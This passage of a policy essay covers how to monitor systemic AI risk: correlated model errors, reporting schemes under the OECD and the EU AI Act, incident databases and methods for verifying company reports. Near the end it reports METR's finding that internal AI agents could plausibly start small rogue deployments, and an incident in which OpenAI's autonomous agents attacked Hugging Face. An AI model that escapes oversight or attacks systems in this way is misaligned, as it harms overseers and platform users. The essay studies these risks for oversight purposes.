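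The result depends heavily on the choice of unit. Suppose, for illustration, that five American companies each own 15% of the computing power and three Chinese companies each own 5%. The index by company is 5 × 225 + 3 × 25 = 1,200, plus at most 100 for the rest, so the index for the same machines is now below the American threshold. If one firm had designed the chips in 90% of the machines, the index by chip designer would be above 8,100.

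Which figure matters depends on the shock. An export ban affects everything under a government's jurisdiction, so the count by country matters. For a bankruptcy, the count by company matters, and for a flaw in a chip, the count by designer. The index by country also measures who has computing power, not who depends on it. It would not change if every hospital in the world switched to a single model running on existing machines.

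### Ten firms and one model

Dependence on a shared model needs a different calculation. If ten firms, like the ten hospitals, each have a 1% chance of an AI failure on any given day, sharing a model makes it much more likely that all ten fail together, but it also makes days with any failure rarer. The chance that at least one firm fails is about 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰) if their models are unrelated, but only 1% if they all use the same one.

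| | Ten unrelated models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one firm fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that two or more fail | 0.43% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% |

An official who counted the days with an incident would conclude that the shared model had made the firms almost ten times safer. A good indicator has to record how many firms fail at the same time.

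Agents that fail together also need larger reserves. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates that one AI agent handling money needs $2,245 of capital to cover its losses in all but the worst 1% of cases. In a group of 256 independent agents, a large loss for one tends to coincide with ordinary results for the others, so $153 per agent is enough. If the 256 agents share a base model, each needs $782.

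Most firms are somewhere between the two columns of the table, with models that are different but not unrelated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two models are both wrong:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' separate error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for unrelated models and 1 for models that always fail together. If both error rates are 1%, the formula reduces to 0.0001 + 0.0099ρ. Unrelated models then fail together once in 10,000 days, and identical ones once in 100. A correlation of 0.26 gives a joint failure rate of about 0.27%, or 27 times the rate for unrelated models.

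The correlation of 0.26 is the average that Gorbett and his colleagues found between models from different families when they read judgements about true and false claims from the models' internal activity. Within a family it was 0.36. Those models were wrong far more often than 1% of the time, so the figure of 27 is only an illustration. In the tests, pairing models from different families barely reduced shared errors. Two models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two from different families. With another method of reading the models, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs.

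### How often different models make the same mistake

A model can fail by going offline or by giving a wrong answer. An outage spreads through a shared supplier. Wrong answers can coincide even among firms with no supplier in common, perhaps because developers train their models on much of the same data. A monitor therefore needs separate indicators for outages and for coinciding wrong answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Guessing among the wrong answers would have produced a match 33% of the time. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports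 that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model at 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

A monitor could express this as an effective number of independent models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. For k models with average correlation φ, the effective number is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), which here is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51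 of the 1,000 items, while the expected number for independent judges is less than one. Some of the nine are now old, but better models have been found to make more similar errors, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear.

The effective number is calculated from correlations between pairs of models, which don't determine how often all the models fail together. For example, three models could fail in either of two patterns over a repeating four-day cycle. In the first, all three fail on the first day, and each fails alone on one of the other days. In the second, a different pair fails on each of the first three days, and none fails on the fourth. In both patterns, each model fails on two days and each pair fails together on one, but all three fail together once per cycle in the first pattern and never in the second.

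*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and measures the size of the effect. In its largest test, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The format of the test also matters. When Chen put multiple-choice science questions in open form, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them. A monitor should therefore directly count the tasks on which every model fails, using tasks that resemble the work of hospitals and banks.

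Correlation is not always harmful. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), AI traders in a simulated market kept prices closer to the true value than traders acting at random did. Then every AI trader received commentary falsely claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders except the market maker were AI, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. In a separate test of seven models, pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. The provider result conflicts with Kim and colleagues' finding, though 21 pairs of models are too few to settle the matter. In either case, counting suppliers will overstate how much diversity there is.

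Some philosophers think the worry about shared algorithms is overdone. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines several objections to using one algorithm for all decisions of a kind, including the risk that it shuts the same people out everywhere, and finds none decisive. Kim and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. They simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Part of the difference is legitimate, since weak applicants should do badly everywhere. For a monitor of systemic risk, though, fairness is secondary to the problem that the hospitals would all need the same spare ambulances on the same day.

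### Risks outside finance

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to use "state of the art" methods to estimate and model the four risks it singles out as systemic, in the AI Act's narrower sense of the word. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define "state of the art" and that experts do not agree on what it should mean. Engineers at a nuclear plant can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do this for a model that millions of people use for purposes its developer never considered.

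Jackson and colleagues compare two proposals. One breaks a scenario, such as a cyberattack, into steps and estimates the likelihood and harm of each. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the chance of one event depends on others. Dependence between steps can change the estimate a great deal. If an attack takes three steps, each with a 10% chance of success, multiplying them gives an overall chance of 1 in 1,000. But an attacker skilled enough to manage the first step may have a 50% chance at each of the other two, which raises the overall chance to 1 in 40.

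All four risks in the code begin with what a model can do, and companies can test that. A systemic monitor would also look at the world the model enters. It could pair each risk with a weakness that somebody can count:

- For biological weapons, the share of synthetic DNA sold by companies that screen their orders.
- For cyberattacks, the number of days that hospitals and power companies take to install an urgent security fix.
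- For loss of control, the share of essential services where an AI agent can change settings without human approval, and the time it takes to cut off its access.
- For manipulation, the share of voters who get most of their election information from the same one or two chatbots.

The indicator for manipulation is the weakest because it measures how many people a manipulative model could reach but not whether it would persuade them.

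Slow social effects are even harder to measure. The UN panel mentions psychological dependency, the loss of expertise, and a gradual erosion of the shared reality that public trust depends on. No single event marks their start, and their causes are hard to separate. Surveys can show that trust in news is falling, but it was falling in many countries before chatbots existed. It may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

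The monitor can measure some slow effects if it starts early. For example, hospital staff who have not sorted patients by hand for a year could do a yearly exercise without the software to show whether they are getting slower or making more mistakes. Comparing hospitals that adopted the software early with similar ones that adopted it late would help to separate its effect from other causes, but only if somebody had tested the staff beforehand. No comparable test exists for shared reality. The monitor should keep such effects on its list, with a written judgement and a statement that it has no good measure, because officials easily forget effects that are left out of the data.

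### When firms manage to the indicator

An indicator is most reliable when nobody has a reason to change it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. For example, regulators require the most systemically important banks to hold extra capital, and some large banks have shrunk their balance sheets just before the reporting date and expanded them again afterwards. The reported figures were accurate for that day but understated the risk during the rest of the year.

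Institutions can game AI indicators in similar ways. A hospital that has to show it uses two suppliers can sign a second contract with a vendor that resells the same model. A bank can slightly adapt a bought model and report it as "internally developed", or rate a service as less than critical. None of this requires a false statement, so checking the reports for accuracy will not reveal it.

An indicator can also fail when nobody intends to mislead. Gorbett and colleagues devised a check for shared errors that needs no answer key. They show two models a pair of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they have made the same mistake. Suppose that both models accept the false statement in 10 pairs out of 100, and in 6 of these they also accept the true one. The check finds those 6 but misses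 the other 4, where both models reject the true statement. If a developer then trains the models to stop contradicting themselves, which is a sensible improvement, the number of errors the check finds falls towards zero, even though the models may still make all 10 mistakes.

A monitor can make its indicators harder to manipulate. Quarterly averages are harder to change at the last minute than figures for a single day. Asking which model a product uses, as well as which company sold it, reveals when a second contract adds no protection because both products rely on the same model. Firms also have less reason to manipulate an indicator if crossing its level leads only to a closer look rather than a fine. Unannounced exercises are better still, because a hospital can do well in one only if its staff can sort patients without the software. But they are expensive and disruptive, so they make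 most sense where cheaper indicators have already crossed their level.

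## Collecting reports from companies and governments

Most of the indicators in the last section depend on facts that only companies and governments hold, so a monitor has to ask them for reports. These can be periodic reports, which describe how an organisation normally works whether or not anything has gone wrong, or incident reports, which describe a single event.

Yearly reports and incident reports each give a partial view of systemic risk. A good yearly report from the company behind the hospitals' model would have shown the shared dependence months before the faulty update, but not that some employers would miss payroll in countries where no bank used the model, because nobody had traced that connection. Incident reports could show that connection, but only after the failure. They also miss any dependence that has never failed, however dangerous it is.

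### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The main international scheme for periodic reports grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in May 2023. Later that year the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, with 11 recommended actions. In February 2025 the OECD opened a questionnaire based on the code, and it publishes the answers.

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions under seven headings. They cover topics such as how an organisation identifies risks, tests its systems, protects privacy and labels AI-generated content. Nearly all are open questions, and the only one marked for a yes-or-no answer is whether the organisation uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to help identify risks. Another asks how it works with others to address risks, "in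 particular systemic risks", without defining the term. None asks how many hospitals or banks use a product, whose model or cloud it runs on, or how long customers could manage without it. A company could therefore answer every question fully without disclosing how much hospitals or banks depend on it.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, examined the first reporting cycle. By late November 2025, 24 organisations had reported: nine from Japan, seven from the United States and eight from six other countries. Eighteen had at least 250 employees. The 24 organisations included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*. An organisation can take part only if its home country belongs to the OECD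 or its AI partnership, or adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. This rule excludes Chinese developers, as well as companies from up to 13 countries that support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

The study found that reporting is valuable, and that much of the benefit goes to the companies themselves. Writing the report can help a company settle who is responsible for what, find gaps and gather scattered policies in one place. Business customers can also use the reports when they choose a supplier.

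Comparing the reports is much harder. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mostly about specific models. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. About a third relied heavily on links to web pages, which a company can change or delete later. Most did not separate what the organisation already did from what it planned to do, and few gave figures such as error rates. Some of the developers under the heaviest public scrutiny could have said the most, but they gave less detail and pointed readers to their published policies.

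Suppose one company writes that it "has processes to restore service", and another that it restored service within 40 minutes in its last test. A monitor could not build an indicator from answers like these, because the first company may be faster or slower than the second, or may never have tried to restore service.

These findings about comparability are solid, since Bogen and colleagues reviewed all 24 reports. Their evidence on awareness of the framework is weaker, because it comes from 110 survey responses gathered through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. It is more telling that fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped to design the questionnaire had filled it in. Bogen and colleagues also suggest that companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose their own gaps, so voluntary pressure may not fix the problem.

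The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. Several questions now combine tick boxes with free text, and model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI can each focus on the questions relevant to them. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 57 pledges to report. The OECD's (2026) published list included Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google were not on it, although both had reported in the first cycle. *Inside AI risk management*, which the OECD published in November, draws on 31 reports submitted between June and September. The OECD has extended the deadline for inclusion in its next full analysis from 1 September to 15 January 2027.

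Tick-box answers can at least be counted. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* finds that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, and that 20 of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessments that extend beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems it connects to. This is the framework's most relevant result so far for systemic risk, because a shock would spread through those connections. But it only shows how many organisations say they assess their connections, not what they found.

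### What governments have to report

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written a treaty that obliges governments to report. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and the signatories include the EU, Britain, Japan and the United States. Under Article 24, each country must report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, in a format the conference decides. The country must explain what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them, and how it addresses risks from other private companies.

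The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. It had not entered into force by the end of 2025. A country that joined during 2026 would have until 2028 to file its first report, so no government's report is overdue yet.

These reports will probably be more useful for peer review than for counting dependencies. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. A government could report in full on how it prevents discrimination by hospital software without mentioning that all the hospitals use the same model. However, the conference is free to choose the format, so it could ask each government whether it can find out which AI suppliers its essential services depend on. It would be useful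 to learn even that a dozen governments cannot.

### Incident reporting at the OECD and in the EU

The OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, published in February 2025, lists 29 criteria that countries can build into their own forms so that records from different countries can be compared. The framework does not require anyone to submit information to the OECD.

The OECD also runs an incident monitor, which collects news articles and uses AI to label them. It calls actual harm an "incident" and potential harm a "hazard". The monitor has the great advantage of not needing companies' cooperation, but its entries cover different kinds of things. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* (2026) classes an article about a continuing wave of attacks as an incident, so many separate events can become one entry. Another entry, the OECD's *AI Agent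 Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026), is based on a report that 32% of organisations had suffered breaches involving the interfaces through which programs exchange data. According to the automatic explanation beneath it, AI was involved only indirectly. A rise in entries may therefore reflect more harm, more journalism or a change in the labelling.

The EU's AI Act goes further by making reporting a legal duty. Article 73 covers providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes software for hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency patients. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, in the Act's narrower sense.

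| | OECD common framework | OECD incident monitor | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU, models with systemic risk (Article 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Each country decides | A news article about harm or possible harm | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Similar harms; the code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, such as theft of the model |
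| Deadline | Each country decides | None | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Each country decides | Anyone who visits the website | National market surveillance authority | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Each country decides | Public | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Authorities must protect trade secrets |

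Only the Article 55 duty to report serious incidents clearly has practical effect in December 2026. It has applied since 2 August 2025 under *Article 113* of the EU AI Act, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine providers covered by the duty. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

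It is unclear whether providers have to report incidents under Article 73 yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have taken effect on 2 August 2026 with most of the Act. But the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk are in Chapter III, so a provider can reasonably argue that it has no high-risk system yet and therefore nothing to report. The European Commission's draft guidance and reporting form, published in September 2025 and described in its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), assumed the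 earlier timetable.

Even with every duty in force, the faulty update might produce few reports. The software that ranks emergency patients would be high-risk, but the hospitals recovered, so the disruption was serious but hardly irreversible. On a plain reading, the vendors would therefore have to report only if a patient died or was seriously harmed. If the software is also a medical device, its maker would report most such harm under medical-device law instead. The Act exempts fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring, so the banks' vendors would probably not have to report under Article 73. The banks would report a major computer failure to their financial supervisors under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, on the standard forms that A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* mentions. The company that runs the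 model would report to the AI Office only if the model was advanced enough and the harm serious enough.

The notices would arrive at different offices on different forms, and no office would be responsible for matching them. The reporting triggers make sense for product safety, where the legal question is whether one system hurt someone. For systemic risk, a monitor would want a trigger based on spread, such as any failure that interrupts essential services at ten or more organisations for over an hour, even if nobody is hurt.

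### A global database for finance

In *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025), Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok propose a worldwide database of AI incidents in financial markets. They searched regulators' websites for cases since 2010 and found 20 trading errors that they attribute to AI. None appeared in any of four public AI incident databases. Those databases depend on news reports and volunteers, whereas financial firms usually report failures to their regulator confidentially.

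Only regulators would file reports, and part of the database would be public. Each record would have 15 fields, including the region, the type of trading system, the share of trades that AI carried out, the size of the price movement, and whether a human was supervising. A case would qualify if AI-driven trades moved a price by more than 5%, or pushed trading volume more than 20% away from its 30-day average.

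Several of the ideas come from aviation. The database would work like a plane's black box, recording what happened for later study instead of broadcasting it live, because news of a trading fault could start a panic. Gupta and colleagues also want finance to take near misses as seriously as aviation does. They admire the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which American pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes without fear of discipline unless they were grossly negligent. They credit the system with contributing to a 95% fall in deaths in commercial aviation over two decades, though safer aircraft and better training also contributed, and reporting's share of the fall is unknown. They conclude from health care that learning from errors depends on sound reporting systems, usually voluntary ones, and on lowering the cultural and legal barriers to reporting.

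The proposal leaves out arguably the most important part of the aviation system, which is that the person who saw the mistake writes the report. Under the proposal, a trader who noticed something odd would have to tell the firm, the firm would have to tell the regulator, and the regulator would have to decide that the case was significant. Near misses are unlikely to get through all three steps, and the thresholds would exclude most of them anyway.

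The records would also omit all dates and times, so that nobody could work out which firm was involved. This may well persuade firms and regulators to take part, but it removes the information a systemic monitor most needs. Suppose regulators in Tokyo, Frankfurt and New York each record an 8% fall in the price of some share. The three falls may have a common cause if they happened within the same hour, but probably don't if they happened in three different years. The records would look the same in both cases. They also have no field for the model or its supplier, so nobody could tell from the database that the three firms had bought the same one. To fix this, the database could show the dates and suppliers to regulators and leave them out of the public version.

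To test the database, Gupta and colleagues used software to generate 2,999 artificial records modelled on the 20 real cases. They report that the type of AI system affected trading more than the region did, and that risks spread evenly across regions. The artificial records can show that the database software works, but they are not evidence about real markets, because their patterns come from the program that generated them and from 20 cases.

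### Estimating how many incidents go unreported

The 20 missing cases raise the question of how many incidents are on no list. When two lists overlap, a monitor can estimate this number with a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose that one list holds 60 AI incidents from a given year, another holds 40, and 12 appear on both. Between them the lists contain 88 different incidents (60 + 40 − 12). Of the 40 on the second list, 12 are also on the first, which is 30%. If the second list is a fair sample of all incidents, the first list must have caught about 30% of them all. Its 60 incidents are then 30% of the total, which makes the total 60 / 0.3 = 200. The general formula, for lists of length n₁ and n₂ with m incidents in common, is

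N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

By this estimate, 112 incidents are on neither list. Because the two lists share only 12 incidents, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 120 to 265.

A larger problem is the assumption that the second list is a fair sample, which requires that an incident on the first list be no more likely than any other to appear on the second. This is almost certainly false when both lists draw on the news. A widely reported chatbot scandal will appear on both, while a fault in a hospital's scheduling software will probably appear on neither. The prominent cases inflate the overlap, which makes both lists look more complete than they are and the estimate too low.

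Excluding prominent incidents can change the estimate considerably. If ten of the 12 shared incidents were so prominent that any list would have included them, they don't show how well the lists cover ordinary incidents. Without them, the lists hold 50 and 30 incidents and share two, which gives an estimate of 50 × 30 / 2 = 750 ordinary incidents, or 760 in all after adding back the ten.

| Famous incidents certain to reach both lists | Estimated total |
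|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| 5 | 280 |
| 8 | 424 |
| 10 | 760 |

So the same two lists are compatible with 200 incidents or with nearly 800. The higher figures are very imprecise, since the last one depends on just two incidents that appear on both lists, but the direction of the error is clear.

The estimate can also be too high. If the two lists describe some incidents so differently that an analyst misses four of the 12 matches, the estimate rises to 60 × 40 / 8 = 300. Such misses are more likely when records omit dates or suppliers. Lists that cover different things, such as incidents in finance and incidents reported in newspapers, may have no entries in common. None of the 20 regulatory cases appeared in the four public databases, and the formula cannot give an estimate when the overlap is zero. A monitor would do best to compare lists that draw on different sources but cover the same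 sector, such as hospitals' own fault logs and patients' complaints, and to make separate estimates for famous and obscure incidents.

### Choosing the rules for reporting

In December 2025, 36 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society in 12 countries met privately in London to discuss these problems. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* records the ideas that won notable support, though not a consensus. Participants thought that purely voluntary systems miss serious harms because companies fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and that purely compulsory systems get thin reports written only to comply. They favoured compulsory reporting of severe incidents and voluntary reporting of near misses.

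Some evidence supports the first worry. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) describes what leading developers disclose about incident reporting. It found no published framework for serious incidents from Google DeepMind, only a statement that the company would "aim to share" information with governments if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

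Dividing incidents by severity seems right, but it leaves out essential services' dependence on AI, which is not an incident. A model provider has little reason to volunteer a list of the hospitals and banks that rely on it, since competitors would want that list. But providing the list doesn't require admitting a fault, so the usual argument that mandatory reporting leads to evasive reports is weaker here. Dependence is the strongest candidate for a legal reporting duty. A short one would be enough, covering which essential services use the product, which outside models and clouds it needs, and how long its worst interruption in the past year lasted.

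Companies write more cautiously when their reports will be made public, which is partly why the Hiroshima reports are vague. Confidential reports can contain more, but the information may stay with the authority that receives it. Under the compromise suggested earlier, national authorities would send the monitor only totals, but they would still have to name the suppliers, though not the hospitals. If two countries each report that their largest AI supplier serves 40% of emergency patients, the monitor cannot tell without the names whether both rely on the same company.

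Companies may also hesitate to share incident details with one another because they fear breaking competition law. The Future Society's participants suggested a legal safe harbour for safety information and trusted intermediaries that would collect reports from many companies and pass them on without names. Banks and power companies already exchange warnings about cyberattacks this way.

An incident form needs both fixed and open questions. The Hiroshima framework's first cycle is a good reason not to rely on open questions, but fixed questions cover only the failures that the people writing the form have thought of. If 40 hospitals fail together for a new reason, the useful information will be in the free text. The fixed part should include the model and its version, the supplier, the start and end times, the number of organisations affected and whether a backup worked. A shared event number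 would also help, by linking separate reports on the same failure from a hospital and the model provider. Both reports are useful because the provider knows what went wrong inside the model, while the hospital knows the effects, such as how long ambulances waited. According to The Future Society, confidentiality clauses in contracts typically prevent the two from seeing each other's data.

A common form would also save companies work. The safety group CeSIA compared the second Hiroshima questionnaire with the EU's rules, and two of its members published the results in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*. Eighty per cent of the questions concern something the EU requires, and 58% of those align strongly or partly with the EU's requirements, or about 46% of the whole questionnaire. A company that complies with EU law could reuse much of its evidence but would have to answer roughly half the questions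 from scratch.

People who report risks most need protection when their company would rather keep quiet. In aviation, NASA receives the reports because it cannot discipline pilots, and the protection excludes accidents and crimes. AI has no equivalent system. Whistleblower laws help, but they generally protect people who reveal a breach of the law, and a dangerous dependence on AI is usually legal. An engineer who knows that the hospitals' backup system has never worked might have no protection if she told the health ministry. The Future Society's participants wanted the law to cover foreseeable harms as well, and to void any non-disclosure agreement that stops an employee from reporting them to the authorities.

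Governments that report problems also need some protection. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. If a health ministry expects similar treatment for announcing that its hospitals rely on the same fragile AI model, it will be tempted to wait until somebody else finds out. Other members could reduce this temptation by agreeing in advance to answer early reports with technical help and not to use them as grounds for trade restrictions.

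## Checking whether the reports are true

Suppose the company behind the hospitals' model files a yearly report containing 200 statements. It writes, for example, that 40 hospitals rely on the model, that a backup can take over within ten minutes, that the model ranks patients equally well in every language the hospitals use, and that a quarter of the company's chips are always free for emergencies. Each statement needs different evidence. A verifier could check the first by asking hospitals, but would have to inspect the data centres to check the last.

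Some statements are too vague to verify. If the company writes that it "takes resilience seriously", no log or contract could disprove it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that plans to audit AI companies are premature, because the companies rarely make structured claims about risk that evidence could confirm or refute. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which has no agreed measure. Dependence is easier to measure, for example by checking whether a hospital has a contract. For both risks, a reporting form has to ask for statements that evidence could disprove.

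### Six levels of checking

| Method | Claims it can settle | Access it needs | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing a report with public records | Whether the report agrees with known facts, such as the dates of outages | None | Private contracts and unreleased models |
| Interviewing staff | Whether people follow the written procedures | Employees who are free to talk | Whatever staff don't know or are afraid to say |
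| Testing a model from outside | What a released model does on a given set of tasks | An ordinary account, or a copy of the model | Earlier versions, internal use, and who depends on the model |
| Testing with internal access | What unreleased models can do | Unreleased versions and the models' written reasoning | Most of the company's daily practice |
| Placing assessors inside the company | Whether daily practice matches the report | Offices, documents, internal tools and staff | Whatever the agreement excludes |
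| Measuring computing hardware | How much computing a site is doing | Data centres and their chips | The purpose of the computing, and undeclared sites |

The methods are ordered roughly from least to most intrusive. Measuring hardware is last because it requires access to data centres, some of which belong to other companies, though it may reveal less about a company's secrets than a frank interview would.

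### Records and interviews

Monitors can compare a company's reports with public records cheaply and without its consent. If a provider reported no interruptions in September 2026, the thousands of complaints that customers made on 3 September would contradict it. But a lack of complaints doesn't prove that a service never failed, since hospitals seldom post their faults online.

Interviews can show whether a company follows its own rules. If the rules require a backup drill every month, for example, reviewers can ask the engineer on night duty when the last one took place.

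Asking staff is a less reliable way to measure something. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from AI that automates research was very low, citing a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. A verifier should likewise report separately whether a claim is true and whether the company has shown that it is.

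Besides the published report, METR could use material from an earlier review, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. This material included five passages missing from the public version of that report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

### Testing a model from outside

An outside tester gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. The scores could show whether the model ranks patients equally well in different languages.

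The international network of AI institutes has tried to make such tests comparable between countries. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint test in November 2024, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested the model's academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it made up facts when answering questions about a text.

The second test, in 2025, is closer to what the hospitals need. The institutes tested two models that anyone can download, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They checked whether the models would help with crimes, violate privacy or intellectual property, or break their rules when users tried to manipulate them. The safeguards were generally slightly less effective in other languages than in English. The institutes also had an AI model grade the answers,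 and found that people still needed to check its grades.

In July 2025 the institutes moved on to agents, testing them for fraud, cyberattack skills and leaks of sensitive information. They focused more on the method than on the scores, and studied how much results depend on settings such as the number of attempts an agent gets. If a company reports a score of 90% and an institute measures 80%, the company may have lied, or it may have given the agent three attempts where the institute gave it one. So a reported score is hard to verify unless the company also reports the settings.

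Outside tests miss some risks, and better methods will not fix this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that severe risks can arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked a platform where developers share AI models. The problem arose so early in development that no test of a finished model could have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it now works as an assessor inside OpenAI, but the example supports it.

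### Testing with internal access

If a company cooperates, testers can examine versions of its models that the public never sees. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of deception, autonomy over long tasks and cyberattack skills, among other things.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the text the models write while reasoning, and to unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures.

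Nobody could have reached this conclusion by testing released models alone. But METR acknowledges that the terms placed few obligations on the companies. Any company could withdraw without public notice before it approved the use of its private information. Companies could also redact unpublished facts, and METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

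### Assessors inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

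A case from August shows why access to internal documents matters. In its public risk report, Anthropic described the boost that AI gave its research as large but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR could read. Its central estimate there was a factor of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public statement may well have been true, but readers could not tell from it how close the figure was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but also found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's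 early-warning threshold.

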